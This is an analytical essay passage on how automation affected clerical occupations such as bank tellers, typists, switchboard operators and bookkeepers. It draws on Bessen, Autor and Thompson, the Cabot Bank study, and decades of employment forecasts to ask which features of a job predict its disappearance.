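The elasticity has to be somewhat above one for automation to add jobs. When *s* is small, employment is roughly 1 + *s*[ε(1 − *m*) − 1], so it rises only if ε is greater than 1/(1 − *m*), which is 1.11 in this example. Customers have to respond more strongly to price cuts if the machine is more expensive or if labor is only part of the cost, as it usually is, because the price then falls less.

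Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives weaving as an example of demand that responded strongly to lower prices. During the nineteenth century, power looms cut the labor needed per yard of cloth by 98%, but factories employed more weavers than before because they wove more than fifty times as much cloth. If the machines cost a tenth as much as the labor they replaced, the formula implies an elasticity of at least 1.8. The real figure may have been lower, because growing populations and incomes also raised the demand for cloth, and a count of factory jobs leaves out people who had woven at home.

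### Cash machines and bank tellers

Economists often use bank tellers to argue that automation need not destroy an occupation. American banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s and greatly increased their number from the mid-1990s. The machines gave out cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks.

Bessen finds that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. He concludes that ATMs increased the demand for tellers enough to preserve their jobs.

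His figures imply a slightly less favorable result. Thirteen tellers is 65% of 20, and 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93, so urban branches employed about 7% fewer tellers at the end of the period than at the start. Banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number level. They may also have had reasons to expand besides cash machines, since federal law began to allow banks to open branches across state lines in the 1990s. Growth in branches offset most of the loss, but this case doesn't show how much of that growth the cash machines caused.

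Over a longer period, teller employment clearly grew, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School. It later fell 38%, from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Tellers*. The number of bank branches fell 19% over the same ten years, according to a Federal Reserve study cited in *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a hiring guide from eSkill, which sells tests for job applicants. These figures imply that the average branch lost nearly a quarter of its tellers. Between 1988 and 2004, new branches had made up for most of the jobs lost at each branch, but between 2014 and 2024 banks cut both the number of branches and the number of tellers at each one.

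Mobile banking is a likely reason for the branch closures. A customer who drew cash from a machine might still visit the branch to deposit a check or ask about a loan, so a bank could gain customers by opening another branch. People who deposit checks and transfer money on their phones have less reason to visit one. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond find that in the most recent period banks closed about 5% of branches a year where customers were quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and less than 2% where customers were slowest. They link the closures to technology, because younger, more educated and financially sophisticated households adopted mobile banking quickly.

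Cash machines and phones both let customers serve themselves, but they had opposite effects on demand for branches. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks wanted more of them, while phones gave customers a substitute for the branch. The formula covers only the first effect because it assumes that the relationship between price and demand stays the same, so nobody could have used it in 2004 to predict the closures that followed.

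Tellers still held 339,200 jobs in 2025, according to a federal count quoted by eSkill. That is higher than Data USA's figure but about 43% below the 2010 level. eSkill also quotes a federal projection of roughly 294,500 teller jobs in 2035, a 13% fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative support as a whole shrinking by 4%. The bureau assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, so faster progress in AI could make both declines steeper.

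### Are the remaining tasks harder or easier?

Automation also changed what tellers did. Bessen says handling cash became less important and dealing with people more important, as banks relied on tellers to sell financial services to customers they knew. The demand formula cannot account for this because it assumes that the remaining work pays the same and that the same people can do it.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines what happens when those assumptions fail. Expertise is the ability to do a task that most workers could not do without training. Autor and Thompson argue that automation raises the expertise an occupation requires if it removes the easier tasks and lowers it if it removes the harder ones. Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed.

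| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks open to automation | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Computing prices, compiling inventories |
| Typical remaining tasks | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Workers, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (+175%) |
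| Hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

Average hourly pay rose by about a quarter over the same years, according to Autor and Thompson's figures. Relative to other workers, accounting clerks' pay therefore rose by only about a tenth, and inventory clerks' pay fell by almost a third.

The model behind this comparison ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by the expertise they need. A worker with expertise *e* can do every task up to *e* and none above it. An occupation with rank φ combines all the expert tasks from 0 up to φ with some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and no machine takes over. Machines do every expert task up to a level *I*, and each worker in the occupation must be able to do everything else. A worker therefore qualifies for the occupation if

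φ ≤ max(*e*, *I*)

Suppose machines advance from 0.3 to 0.5 on the expertise scale. An occupation of rank 0.4 had been open only to workers with expertise of at least 0.4, or 60% of the workforce, because the model spreads workers evenly along the scale. Now machines do all its expert tasks and anyone can do the rest. Less expert workers move in, employment jumps, and pay drops to what other unskilled jobs offer. An occupation of rank 0.8 still needs a worker from the top 20%. That worker now spends less time on easy tasks and more on hard ones, and so produces and earns more. In the model, pay in each occupation rises as machines advance, except for one sudden drop when they reach its hardest task.

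### Measuring expertise by counting words

To test the argument, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay, so they used the words in official job descriptions. Specialists develop their own vocabulary because it is quicker, but they avoid it with outsiders, who might not understand it. The government writes these descriptions mainly for job-seekers and employers, so Autor and Thompson assume that a technical term appears only where avoiding it would take many more words.

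They scored each word with an index based on how often it appears in a large collection of school and college reading, and on how widely it is spread across subjects. "Elasticity" counts as an expert word because it is uncommon and usually signals economics. "Pernicious" is uncommon too, but it turns up in writing about almost anything. The index is

10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4)

where *U* is the word's frequency, adjusted for its spread. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted each score from 100 so that a higher number meant more expertise, averaged the words in each task, and then averaged the tasks in each occupation.

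The method makes some obvious mistakes. It gives a low score to one of a physicist's tasks, devising procedures for the physical testing of materials, because the description uses ordinary words, and it treats "mop" as an expert word because it is fairly rare in print. Autor and Thompson reduced the second kind of error by lowering the scores of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Managers still get low scores because their official task descriptions are vague. Across occupations in general, though, the measure correlates well with pay, accounting for about a third of the differences in pay between occupations in 1980 and half in 2018.

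Autor and Thompson then compared the tasks in a 1977 federal dictionary of occupations with those in the 2018 version of O*NET, the database that replaced it. They used a language model to convert each description into numbers that represent its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018 and as removed if it didn't. Tasks from 2018 with no match in 1977 counted as added. They did this for 303 occupations and compared the results with census data on jobs and pay.

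File clerks show how the calculation works. About 13% of their 1977 tasks disappeared, including operating a keypunch. Those tasks scored −1.55 on average, against 0.22 for the whole occupation, so removing them raised its expertise by 0.13 × (0.22 + 1.55), or 0.23. New tasks, including entering data into computer systems, made up about 5% of the 2018 list and scored so low that they reduced expertise by 0.28, leaving the work slightly less expert overall. But the method counts the switch from punching data onto cards to typing it into a computer as one task lost and another gained, even though the work is much the same.

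### What Autor and Thompson found

Pay generally moved in the predicted direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's expertise (a standard deviation measures how widely occupations differ) was associated with about 18% higher pay. Removing easy tasks was associated with higher pay and removing hard ones with lower pay. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher pay.

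Employment moved the other way. An increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5% fewer jobs per decade, while 10% more tasks was associated with about 14% more jobs. Autor and Thompson explain the decline by the fact that fewer people can do a harder job. These are averages across occupations that differ in many other ways, and the change in expertise alone accounts for only about 2% of the variation in job growth.

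Employers may drop tasks for reasons other than technology, so Autor and Thompson also looked separately at routine tasks, which computers were most likely to have taken over. They classified the tasks with GPT-4.1, an AI model, and agreed with it on 89 of the 100 they checked. Routine tasks made up 66% of those removed and only 17% of those added. They then calculated how much each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks, and used that figure to predict what happened later. Pay rose where routine tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the hard part.

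### Does the theory cover occupations that vanished?

The routine-task test excludes typists and bank tellers because the AI model classified every task in their 1977 descriptions as routine, which left Autor and Thompson no remaining tasks whose expertise they could average. The United States had about 96% fewer typists in 2025 than at their peak, while more than half of the teller jobs remained, even though the two jobs looked equally easy to automate from their descriptions. The official description of a teller may have left out the dealings with customers that banks later valued.

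The data include telephone operators and three other occupations that lost most of their workers: miscellaneous office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. Autor and Thompson say these four conflict with their model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that no machine can do, and they report results with and without them. Excluding the four makes little difference to the results for expertise and jobs in general, but it matters a lot in the routine-task test. Without them, a one-standard-deviation larger predicted gain in expertise goes with about 15% fewer jobs per decade. With them, the estimate is under 2% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on pay is similar either way.

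The theory therefore explains how surviving occupations change better than it predicts which ones survive. It also explains falling employment less well than it explains pay. In the model, an occupation's hardest task determines who qualifies for it. When a machine takes over an accounting clerk's easy tasks, the hardest task stays the same, so the same people qualify and the number of clerks should hold steady, shrinking only relative to easier occupations. But the number fell by a third. Autor and Thompson measure the average difficulty of the tasks, which does rise when the easy ones disappear, but they acknowledge that this is not the quantity in their model.

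Autor and Thompson's other important assumption is that the elasticity of demand is always greater than one, so an occupation whose workers become more productive earns a larger share of spending. This lets them show that automation can reduce experts' pay even when demand is favorable, but it also rules out the simplest explanation for the fall in accounting clerks' employment, which is that demand grew too little to offset the labor saved. In the table of demand examples, employment falls by a third when machines take over half the labor and the elasticity is 0.5. Nobody has shown that those numbers apply to accounting clerks, but they produce the observed loss without any shortage of qualified people. Autor and Thompson accept that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation.

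Weak demand alone would not explain why accounting clerks' pay rose, but a change in who held the jobs could. If firms stopped hiring clerks who only entered bills and kept the better-paid bookkeepers who ran all the accounts, average pay would rise even if no individual got a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in the workforce from changes in pay for the same kind of worker. Their results suggest that both played a part, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

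### What employers asked for

Official descriptions are a poor source for the timing of these changes, because the government revised its occupational dictionary only a few times between 1939 and 1991. Job advertisements show what employers wanted in particular years. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2020) analyzed advertisements printed in the *Boston Globe*, *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal* between 1950 and 2000. It found a large shift from routine tasks toward analysis and dealing with people. A substantial part of that shift took place within narrowly defined job titles, so a study that tracked only the growth and decline of occupations would have missed it.

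*Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022) uses online job advertisements to study office support jobs. When a firm began asking for experience with new software in ads for a job title, it also asked for more skills and added tasks that had belonged to higher-level office staff. Local labor markets where office support jobs used more technology had fewer of those jobs, and college graduates who held them earned more. Pay fell for some other workers, including higher-skilled office workers, who may have lost tasks to the support staff.

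Employers may ask for more in an advertisement than the job requires. Still, both studies fit the experience of secretaries in Maryland law firms, who took on research and drafting as lawyers did more of their own typing. The studies also show that employers have some choice over where the remaining tasks go, since a task that one occupation loses can become part of another.

### Two floors of one bank

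Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied how managers chose to reorganize work after part of it was automated. Between 1998 and 1999, they interviewed workers and managers and watched the work in two departments of "Cabot Bank", their name for one of the twenty largest American banks. In 1994, the bank had introduced cameras that photographed every check and software that read the amounts. The two departments used the same images but reorganized their work in opposite ways.

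The downstairs department processed 2.8 million checks a day. Before the bank introduced check-reading software, a proof machine operator removed the staples, typed in the amount of each check, added up the deposit and tracked down any error. By 1999, the software could read 57% of the checks. Managers split the rest of the operator's work into three jobs. Check preparers removed staples and turned the checks the same way up, keyers typed in the amounts the software could not read, and image balancers found the errors.

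The upstairs department handled the 3% of checks that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests, and large checks whose signatures the bank had to verify. It had divided this work among separate groups of clerks. If a customer who was short of money wrote several checks and then tried to stop them, up to three clerks would each search a large box for the same check. None of them saw the whole problem, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees. Managers replaced these narrow jobs with a single broad one, in which each clerk handled every kind of exception for a particular set of accounts.

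| | Downstairs | Upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before | One broad job | Several narrow jobs |
| After | Three narrow jobs | One broad job |
| Workers for the same volume | 67 to 53 per million checks | 650 to 470 per 65,000 exceptions |
| Average hourly pay, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 before; afterward $9.51 for preparers, $11.00 for balancers and up to $13.50 for keyers | $10.64 to $13.50 |

Autor and colleagues attribute the difference between the two floors to how the remaining tasks were linked. Downstairs, one operator had probably done everything because passing paper checks between people was slow. Once a computer could send an image to anyone, that reason disappeared, and the bank could split the job and pay less for removing staples than for finding errors. Upstairs, the exceptions on an account affected one another. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order could expect a mistaken overdraft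 notice on the same account, but only if she handled both. This interdependence within the job led managers to combine tasks.

The technology did not require either arrangement. A Cabot manager said that some other banks with check images had kept separate clerks for each kind of exception. Downstairs, managers followed a plan from the equipment vendor. Upstairs, the vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and the clerks themselves suggested dividing the work by account. The department made about two-thirds of its productivity gain by reorganizing before the images arrived, and its staff fell from 650 to 530. In principle, the bank could have reorganized years earlier, but managers said they had been busy absorbing other banks they had bought.

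Neither reorganization led to layoffs. Nearly a third of the upstairs clerks had left every year, so the bank could shrink the department by not replacing them. It then looked for recruits who had solved problems in earlier jobs, and it began hiring college graduates for the first time. People with only a high school education had held nearly all of the 180 positions that disappeared. The broader job was better for those who held it, but it closed off an occupation that had been open to people without a degree.

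Downstairs, the number of workers more than doubled in ten years, from 67 to 148, even though each handled more checks. The growth came more from the bank's acquisitions than from any new demand for check processing. Most of the old proof machine operators retrained successfully as image balancers. The keyers' jobs were more exposed to automation, although the best keyers earned more than the balancers. Keyers typed only what the software could not read, so the bank needed fewer of them per million checks each time the software improved.

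## Which features of the work predicted disappearance?

After software began reading checks at Cabot Bank, enough tasks remained for managers to combine or divide. Typing pools had almost no other work once authors typed for themselves. If this difference came from the tasks each job included before automation, someone who examined those tasks might have predicted whether the job would disappear.

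### Eight occupations and six features

Eight office occupations that lost an important task to a machine offer a rough test. Local telephone operators, typists and office stenographers vanished. Bookkeeping machine operators probably did too, although nobody kept a consistent count of them. Private switchboard operators, who answered calls for hotels, hospitals and large firms, lasted longer. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) reports 254,000 switchboard operators in 1988. Only 35,400 remained in 2025, a fall of 86%, so they count as vanished too. Secretaries, court reporters and bookkeepers survived with changed jobs.

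The table scores each occupation in a year before its decline, using what an informed observer could have known then. Court reporting never collapsed, so the table scores it in 1980, shortly before California began testing recording in its courts. The automated task is connecting calls, typing, taking down speech or posting entries to accounts, depending on the occupation. Exceptions are cases the machine could not handle, such as a payment that matches no bill.

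| Occupation (year scored) | Most of the working time on the automated task? | A separable step? | Could the customer do it alone? | Did exceptions stay in the job? | Did law require a named person? | Was demand growing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local telephone operator (1919) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Vanished |
| Private switchboard operator (1970) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Vanished |
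| Typist (1970) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Vanished |
| Office stenographer (1950) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Vanished |
| Bookkeeping machine operator (1960) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Probably vanished |
| Secretary (1980) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Restructured |
| Court reporter (1980) | Yes | No | No | Yes | In many courts | Unclear | Restructured |
| Bookkeeper (1980) | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Restructured |

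Five of the eight occupations vanished, so predicting that all of them would vanish would have been right five times. A feature of the work is useful only if predictions based on it are right more often.

| Feature | Answer that points to disappearance | Occupations sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time | Most of it | 5 of 8 |
| Separable step | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| Customer could do it alone | Yes | 5 of 8 |
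| Exceptions | Other people handled them | 7 of 8 |
| Law | No named person required | 6 of 8 |
| Demand | Not growing | 2 of 7 |

The best predictor of whether an occupation disappeared was whether its workers handled their own difficult cases. Callers who could not complete a call by dialing reached a different group of operators from the one the dial replaced. A typist who could not read a draft asked its author, and a machine operator whose proof sheet did not balance passed the problem to a senior bookkeeper. Secretaries, court reporters and bookkeepers handled most of their own difficult cases, so they still had work after machines took over the easy ones.

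Private switchboard operators helped every confused caller, but their occupation disappeared anyway. In 1970, a caller usually needed the operator to find the right person. Direct numbers for each extension and recorded menus later let callers do much of that themselves. Rating the job by how much callers needed an operator was accurate for the equipment of 1970, but it did not predict what happened once that equipment was replaced.

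Typists show the same weakness in another column. In 1970 an author could type a letter, but each change might mean retyping the page, so a fair observer would have said that authors could not easily manage without a typist. By 1985 they could, because they were able to make changes on a screen. This self-service did more than anything else to end typing as an occupation, but it would have been hard to foresee when typists were at their peak.

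The case of stenographers is one reason that working time is a poor guide to which occupations disappeared. In the earlier example, taking down a letter took half as long as typing it, but shorthand was the part that required a stenographer. Once a machine replaced shorthand, anyone who could type could do the rest.

A task that can be separated from the rest of a job can be given to a machine or a cheaper worker, but its separability doesn't predict what will be left of the job. Typing was as easy to remove from a secretary's job as from a typist's. Large firms had already moved the posting of ledger entries from bookkeepers to machine operators.

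Legal protection correctly predicts the fate of only one more occupation than the blanket forecast does, because only court reporters had it. Secretaries and bookkeepers survived without it.

Demand was growing for nearly all of these services, so it cannot distinguish the occupations that were eliminated from those that were restructured. Economic theory also requires knowing whether people buy more because the price has fallen, which is hard to determine. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dial, and Americans made more calls anyway. Such growth can postpone job losses, as it did for operators until 1970.

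### Why routine work does not separate the two groups

All eight occupations involved a great deal of routine work, the usual explanation for which jobs machines take, but only some of them disappeared. Court reporters write down every word without deciding anything about it, which is closer to following a rule than most of what a secretary does. Bookkeepers spent hours copying and adding figures. Both occupations still exist, while private switchboard operators, who had to work out what each caller wanted, are nearly gone.

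Every task of both typists and bank tellers counted as routine in Autor and Thompson's data, so routineness could not distinguish the two occupations. Routineness is a good guide to which tasks a machine can take over, but an occupation's survival depends more on the tasks that remain and whether the employer gives them to the same people.

Interdependence also doesn't always save a job. At AT&T, the switchboard's links to the rest of the company delayed the loss of the operators' jobs but didn't prevent it. Upstairs at Cabot Bank, the clerks' own tasks were linked, and managers combined them into one job. Links among a worker's own tasks can therefore preserve a job, while links to the rest of the business mostly delay its loss.

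### How much can eight cases prove?

A feature could sort seven of eight occupations correctly by luck. If someone answered "yes" or "no" for each occupation by tossing a coin, the chance of matching at least seven of the eight outcomes would be (8 + 1)/2⁸, or 3.5%. With six features scored this way, the chance that at least one does so well would be 1 − (1 − 0.035)⁶, or about 19%. The real scores were not random, and there are good reasons to expect exceptions to matter, but eight cases are too few to establish that they do.

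The cases are not independent either. The 1950 census counted typists, stenographers and secretaries under one title. They often worked in the same offices and sometimes moved between these jobs. Bookkeepers and bookkeeping machine operators split the same work. A fairer test would choose a large sample of occupations without regard to their outcomes, and have people who did not know those outcomes score the occupations.

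Hindsight affects the scores too. A typist who corrected her employer's grammar was handling exceptions of a sort, and an observer in 1970 might have given her a "yes" on that feature. Such work is easy to dismiss as minor now that the occupation has gone. Hindsight also shaped the choice of the six features, since they came from the histories of these same occupations.

The most serious difficulty is that employers decided which tasks belonged to which job, including who dealt with the exceptions that every office had. Companies that put typists in a central pool took away the telephone calls and visitors that might have kept them employed, and firms that hired women only to run posting machines reserved the corrections for other staff. Whether a job included exceptions therefore partly reflects managers' choices. Knowing whether it does helps predict what will happen to the job as it stands,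 but the prediction can change if a manager redefines the job.

### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Forecasters in the 1980s faced this problem without hindsight. Hunt and Hunt reviewed their methods in 1986, when word processors were common and personal computers were spreading.

The BLS forecast employment from 1982 to 1995 in stages. It projected the whole economy, then the output and employment of each industry. It then estimated staffing ratios, the share of an industry's workers in each occupation, which its analysts adjusted by judgment to allow for new technology. Hunt and Hunt separated the effects of these steps. For typists, the result was:

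28.1% (growth of all employment) + 0.2% (growth of industries that used typists) − 12.5% (lower staffing ratios) = +15.8%

The bureau thus expected offices to use fewer typists for a given amount of business, but it also expected business to grow enough that the number of typists would rise. It forecast growth of 30.0% for secretaries and 24.6% for switchboard operators, and a fall of 7.8% for stenographers. The largest loss it attributed to technology was among telephone operators in central exchanges, whose numbers would have fallen by 55.6% from changes in staffing alone.

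Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University expected computers to do much more. They assumed that a word processor would save 80% of the labor in typing and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990, which together would cut the labor needed for a given amount of typing by 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. They also assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full time and that the others spent a fifth of their time typing. The average secretary therefore spent 39% of her time typing and would save 56% of that, or about 22% of her total time. Finally, they assumed that cheaper typing would not permanently increase the amount of typing.

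Hunt and Hunt objected to most of Leontief and Duchin's analysis. The assumed 80% saving matched the most optimistic claim in a trade magazine, although other studies had found savings of 20 to 50%. Hunt and Hunt also argued that easier corrections would encourage more drafts, and that a firm with one secretary would keep her even if she typed faster. Leontief and Duchin also allowed no productivity growth except from computers, so their model projected that the number of farmers and farm workers would rise by almost half. This assumption isolates the effect of computers but makes their totals hard to use as forecasts.

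J. David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology looked further ahead, to 2000, but only at banking and insurance. His team estimated how much time new technology would save on each clerical function and polled eight experts from each industry. Roessner expected machines that could read text and recognize speech to be widely used by 1992, and artificial intelligence to be producing its own software by 1998. He forecast that clerical jobs in banking would grow from 1.10 million in 1980 to 1.26 million in 1990, then fall to 824,000 in 2000. In insurance they would fall from 924,000 to 568,000.

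The table compares some of these forecasts with the bureau's later counts, which cover slightly different groups of workers. The figures for Roessner's tellers are the number of clerical jobs in banking multiplied by the tellers' share of those jobs.

| Forecast | Group | Start | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | All clerical workers | 18.7 million (1982) | 23.7 million (1995) | 23.7 million |
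| BLS | Typists | 975,000 (1982) | 1,129,000 (1995) | 662,000 |
| Leontief and Duchin | All clerical workers | 18.0 million (1982) | 17.8 million (1995) | 23.7 million |
| Leontief and Duchin | Bank tellers | 494,000 (1982) | 404,000 (1995) | 545,000 |
| Roessner | Bank tellers | 411,000 (1980) | 290,000 (2000) | 555,000 |

The bureau was almost exactly right about clerical work as a whole but badly wrong about typists. According to *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (1997), it seemed clear to the bureau's analysts in 1984 that word processors would reduce the use of typists, but they underestimated by how much. They assumed that a very large number of offices already used the equipment, so they did not expect the decline to speed up.

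Leontief and Duchin forecast typist employment more accurately than their totals suggest. If the amount of typing had grown by 34%, as total employment did in their forecast, their assumptions would imply a 41% fall in the number of typists (1.34 × 0.44 = 0.59). The actual fall from 1982 to 1995 was about 32%. They were far too pessimistic about the rest of clerical work, which kept growing.

Roessner's technologies arrived, but much later than he expected. In 2025, after a long decline, there were still 339,200 bank tellers, more than he had forecast for 2000. Hunt and Hunt doubted that anyone could forecast occupations more than ten years ahead, because the forecaster must guess when an invention will work, what it will cost, how quickly firms will buy it and whether customers will accept it. Roessner's errors support their doubt, at least about timing.

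None of these forecasters predicted that typists and bookkeepers would fare so differently. The BLS expected staffing changes to eliminate 13.6% of bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs and 12.5% of typist jobs. Roessner expected bookkeeping clerks in banks to need 58% less time for the same work by 2000, and typists 54% less. Typist jobs fell 96% from their peak, while bookkeeping is still one of the largest office occupations. The forecasters asked how much of the work machines could do, and by that measure the two jobs looked alike.

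### Could anyone have told in advance?

Hunt and Hunt's general remarks in 1986 came closest to the lesson of typists and secretaries. They expected structured, repetitive back-office jobs to go first, and thought that requiring a variety of skills would help a job survive the automation of any one of them. Having several skills would therefore give a worker a kind of "job insurance".

Hunt and Hunt did not turn it into a forecast for particular occupations. In their shorter report of the same year, they found "no persuasive evidence" of a significant decline to come in clerical work as a whole. They argued that clerical workers were spread across the economy, that their industries were growing quickly, and that products were coming to need more information processing. Administrative support jobs did keep growing, from 22.1 million in 1988 to 25.6 million in 2000. But the later decline was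 large enough to make Hunt and Hunt look complacent for calling it "sheer folly" to shape policy around the chance that clerical jobs might decline.

A later forecast by the bureau, covering 1988 to 2000, shows how hard it was to get individual occupations right even over twelve years. These are Alpert and Auyer's figures:

| Occupation | Jobs in 1988 | Forecast change to 2000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
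| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 2,903,000 | +13.2% | −2.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2,252,000 | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Switchboard operators | 254,000 | +24.3% | −11.4% |
| Central office operators | 43,000 | −14.9% | −39.4% |
| Court reporters, medical transcriptionists and stenographers | 159,000 | −22.8% | −34.4% |
| File clerks | 263,000 | +10.2% | +10.2% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 176,000 | −2.4% | +2.1% |
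| Data entry keyers | 452,000 | −5.6% | +4.2% |

The bureau got the direction of employment change wrong for five of these eight groups. It expected growth for secretaries, bookkeepers and switchboard operators, whose numbers fell, and declines for payroll clerks and data entry keyers, whose numbers rose. Its forecast for file clerks was almost exactly right.

Most of the error came from the staffing ratios. When Alpert and Auyer recalculated the forecast using the true ratios and the bureau's original industry forecasts, the error for switchboard operators fell from 40% to 8%. With the true industry figures and the original ratios, it was still 34%. The bureau forecast reasonably well how fast hospitals and hotels would grow, but not how far they would cut their switchboard staff.

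Another problem is that the forecast grouped court reporters with stenographers and medical transcriptionists, although the law and the courtroom protected only the court reporters. The forecast was right about the group's direction, but it would have been little help to a student deciding whether to spend two or three years learning the stenotype.

By 2002 the bureau was forecasting very different outcomes for typists and secretaries. *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12* forecast that employment would fall 39% for word processors and typists, from 241,000 to 148,000, but only 3% for secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices. It also forecast a fall in telephone operators from 50,000 to 22,000. Typist employment probably fell somewhat faster than forecast, since the household survey found 114,000 full-time typists in 2010, though that figure excludes part-time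 workers. The forecast was a large improvement on earlier ones, but typists had already been losing jobs for three decades.

It did worse on data entry keyers, whose number it projected would fall by only 5% in ten years, from 392,000 to 371,000. There were 131,800 in 2025.

BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the 2002 forecasts got the direction right for 84% of occupations. They predicted average growth of 14.8%, but the actual figure was 0.9%, mostly because of the 2007 to 2009 recession. The bureau judged its analysts' skill by comparing the forecasts with a naive model based on occupations' shares of employment. For office and administrative support jobs, the bureau's error score was 2.59 and the naive model's was 2.75, so its detailed knowledge of office technology improved the forecast for this group only slightly.

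### The 2013 scores

Bessen counted vanished occupations in response to a 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Working with machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702 occupations, estimating the probability that computers could take over each one, perhaps within a decade or two. The model used nine measures of the obstacles to automation, such as the need for originality, negotiation or finger dexterity.

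| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98% |
| Telephone operators | 97% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 97% |
| File clerks | 97% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 96% |
| Word processors and typists | 81% |
| Court reporters | 50% |

The scores set court reporters apart, but they give telephone operators and bookkeepers nearly the same probability of automation. Typists, who had already lost most of their jobs, score as safer than bookkeepers, perhaps because finger dexterity counted as an obstacle to automation. Typing does require dexterity, but that did not protect typists' jobs when their employers learned to type.

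Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs would disappear, so the number of bookkeepers in 2025 does not refute them. But it does show that their scores are of limited use. Most office occupations scored above 95%, and differences within that group don't predict which jobs will shrink slowly and which will nearly disappear. The BLS in 1982, Roessner in 1984, and Frey and Osborne in 2013 all rated bookkeepers as more exposed than typists.

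### Which office jobs are going next?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, and that typists, telephone operators, switchboard operators and data entry keyers will have the four steepest percentage declines of any occupations. The table compares the projected rates with the actual rates over the previous quarter-century. The earlier counts come from Alpert and Auyer for 2000 and from the 2002 forecast, and the past rates are approximate because occupational classifications later changed.

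| Occupation | Earlier count | 2025 | 2035 (projected) | Average change per year to 2025 | Average change per year, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processors and typists | 241,000 (2002) | 40,400 | 26,500 | −7.5% | −4.1% |
| Telephone operators | 50,000 (2002) | 3,500 | 2,500 | −10.9% | −3.2% |
| Switchboard operators | 225,000 (2000) | 35,400 | 26,200 | −7.1% | −3.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 471,000 (2000) | 131,800 | 98,200 | −5.0% | −2.9% |
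| File clerks | 290,000 (2000) | 76,200 | 64,200 | −5.2% | −1.7% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 180,000 (2000) | 159,600 | 134,300 | −0.5% | −1.7% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2,125,000 (2000) | 1,532,400 | about 1,447,000 | −1.3% | −0.6% |

The bureau expects all of these declines to slow except that of payroll clerks. This is plausible, because the workers who remain after a long decline may do the tasks that are hardest to automate. But the bureau's own reviewers have found that its past projections tended to be conservative, as they were for typists and switchboard operators. If the number of typists kept falling at its recent rate, about 19,000 would remain in 2035 instead of the 26,500 the bureau projects.

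Percentage declines also don't show how many jobs each occupation would lose. Bookkeeping clerks would decline by 5.6% over the decade, but that is about 86,000 jobs, nearly as many as the roughly 95,000 that the six smaller occupations in the table would lose combined.

The six features suggest that data entry keying is likely to disappear. Keyers spend nearly all their time on one separable task, which customers can do themselves by filling in a form online. A keyer who cannot read an entry usually sends it back to somebody else, and no general rule requires a named person to type the data. Only demand favors the job, because organizations collect more data than ever, but growing demand did not save typists.

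The same description would have fitted keyers in 1988, yet their number rose over the next twelve years before falling by 72% between 2000 and 2025. A 1988 forecast based on these features would have looked wrong for more than a decade. The bureau projects that the occupation will be 79% below its 2000 level in 2035, just short of the 80% decline that counts here as vanishing. If it instead kept shrinking at its recent rate, about 79,000 keyers would remain, and the decline would pass 80%.

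File clerks have much the same profile. Filing and retrieving documents are separable tasks, and the people who need the documents can now do both by saving and searching. What remains is mostly paper records and questions about what an organization must keep or may show to whom. Those questions are exceptions, but a lawyer or records manager often settles them. On the bureau's projection, employment of file clerks in 2035 would be 78% below its 2000 level. At the recent rate of decline, it would be about 85% below.

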